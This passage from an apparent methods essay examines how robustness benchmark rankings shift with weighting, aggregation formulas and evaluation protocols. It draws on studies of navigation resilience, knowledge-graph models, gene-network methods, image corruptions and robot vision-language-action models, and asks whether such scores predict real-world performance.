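A ranking can also depend on choices that more data would not settle. Baweja (2026) tested this for navigation systems in *How Stable Is a PNT Resilience Score?* Baweja scored seven simulated designs on seven categories of resilience. The designs ranged from a basic satellite receiver to one that also used motion sensors, a clock and ground-based radio. Baweja then drew 2,000 random sets of weights for each of five conditions: normal operation, jamming, two kinds of false signal and a combined attack.

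In normal operation, 22% of the weight draws produced a different winner from the usual one. Under each attack, only about 1% did, because the most diverse design was clearly the best. When the weights were close to equal, the winner changed in 0.4% of draws over all conditions, so the 22% is partly due to extreme weights that hardly anyone would choose. Baweja also included a basic receiver falsely described as using every protective technique. It scored 0.69 in normal operation, while a receiver that actually had motion sensors scored 0.34.

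For a robustness score, the same test would draw random weights for the shifts and count how often the leader changed. A simpler test is to find the weight at which the leader changes. Vision perturbations have 45% of the weight in Chen and colleagues' average. If the other four domains share the remaining weight equally, π0.5 has the best retention until the weight on vision reaches about 58%, after which TBD-VLA leads. TBD-VLA is therefore worth considering for a robot that will mostly face camera problems.

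Small changes in the weights may have little effect on the ranking. In *Token Arena* (2026), which ranks services that run AI models, raising one weight by ten percentage points never changed the leader in 30 trials and moved no service in the top ten by more than two places.

The formula can matter more. Gul and Bhat (2026), in *When Metrics Disagree*, ranked 20 models that fill in missing facts in databases, using five datasets, four metrics and seven ways of combining the results. Six of the seven methods put DualE first, but ComplEx ranked anywhere from 2nd to 14th. On one dataset, ComplEx's mean rank (the average position it gave to the right answer) was 3,623, while no other model's was above 808. Methods that multiply scores or emphasise the worst one probably ranked it lower because of this.

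Gul and Bhat then removed one metric at a time. Models moved by 1.1 to 3.3 places on average without mean rank, depending on the method, but by only 0.2 to 0.5 without the share of correct answers in the top ten. Removing a metric changes the ranking less when it overlaps with the others. In a robustness score, removing one of several similar blur tests should likewise have less effect than removing the only test of delayed commands.

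In *Quantifying Ranking Instability Across Evaluation Protocol Axes in Gene Regulatory Network Benchmarking*, Kendiukhov (2026) examined methods that predict which genes control which others, and counted how often a pair of methods swapped places in the ranking when the evaluation protocol changed. A random reordering would reverse about half of the pairs.

| What changed | Pairs reversed | Rate |
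|---|---|---|
| Which candidate gene pairs to score | 22 of 135 | 16.3% |
| Tissue the data came from | 26 of 135 | 19.3% |
| Database of accepted answers | 34 of 106 | 32.1% |
| Rules for matching gene names | 0 of 165 | 0.0% |

The confidence intervals in this study are probably too narrow, because the same few methods appear in many of the pairs. Still, the table is a useful example of how to report robustness. A designer could publish the same count for a change of reference model, severity range, metric or averaging method, usually without running new tests. The percentages don't apply to other sets of methods, because they depend on how close the compared methods are.

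### What the shifts really test

A precise and stable ranking can still measure the wrong thing. In Chen and colleagues' tests, even the mildest perturbations cause surprisingly large losses. π0.5 succeeds in 97% of clean attempts, but its success rate falls by at least 21 percentage points under the mildest level of each of the 22 perturbations. Light JPEG compression at quality 90, which most people would barely notice, lowers it to 74.5%. Yet π0.5 still succeeds in 93% of attempts with five extra objects in the scene, the strongest level of that perturbation.

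The models may really be that sensitive, or some other difference between the clean and perturbed attempts could have caused the pattern. Chen and colleagues don't explain it, but they could test this by running the perturbation software with its strength set to zero. The answer would greatly affect how to read the scores, because π0.5's perturbed success is 64.6% of its clean result but 84% of its result under light compression.

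The description of a shift can also be ambiguous. In the main text, Navarro and colleagues call the UNSEEN scenes in BackgroundAgents "perturbed counterparts" of crowded scenes, which suggests they removed the background road users, but their appendix says the test exposes models to crowded scenes. If they did remove those road users, the removal could explain the fall in collision rates, and the benchmark tests an ability other than coping with crowds.

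Training on the test shifts can also distort the ranking. Hendrycks and Dietterich's rule forbids this but doesn't cover training on similar corruptions, which can have much the same effect. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (2021) created 30 new corruptions and selected the ten least like those in ImageNet-C, while keeping average difficulty similar for a model with standard training. Several training methods that use altered images did worse on the new set, which suggests that part of their advantage came from those images resembling the original test corruptions.

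The problem is harder to avoid with models trained on images from the web, which already include blurred and heavily compressed pictures. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that most ImageNet-C corruptions are no longer new to such models. They designed six stranger distortions as a replacement and found that the best models matched or beat the best human observers even on these. This is good evidence that the models' progress comes from more than familiarity with blur, but the new distortions will also become less useful as a test if developers train on them.

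### Whether scores predict performance in use

The most useful check is to score models first and then see how well they work in practice. Robotics studies come closest to this. In *MolmoSpaces* (2026), simulated success at picking up objects correlated at 0.96 with success on real robots. *REALM* (2025) also found consistently high correlations between simulated and real progress on tasks, both overall and under individual perturbations.

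These results support using simulators to compare how well robots perform. They don't show that retention in simulation predicts retention on a real robot, or that it helps a buyer who already knows the shifted success rate. A ratio can be much harder to predict than the two results it comes from, especially when the models being compared have similar ratios.

A weaker test is to predict results on one part of an existing benchmark from results on the other parts. Gul and Bhat left out one dataset at a time and predicted its ranking from the remaining four. The rank correlations averaged between 0.38 and 0.57, depending on how they combined the metrics, and with even the best methods, the predicted winner was correct only a quarter of the time.

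The same test on Chen and colleagues' results treats vision as the unknown shift. Across the seven models, average retention in the other four domains has a rank correlation of 0.61 with success under vision perturbations. π0.5 leads in those four domains but comes fourth on vision. Clean success has the same correlation with the vision ranking. Seven models are too few for a firm conclusion, but here retention under familiar shifts predicted performance under a new kind of shift no better than clean success did.
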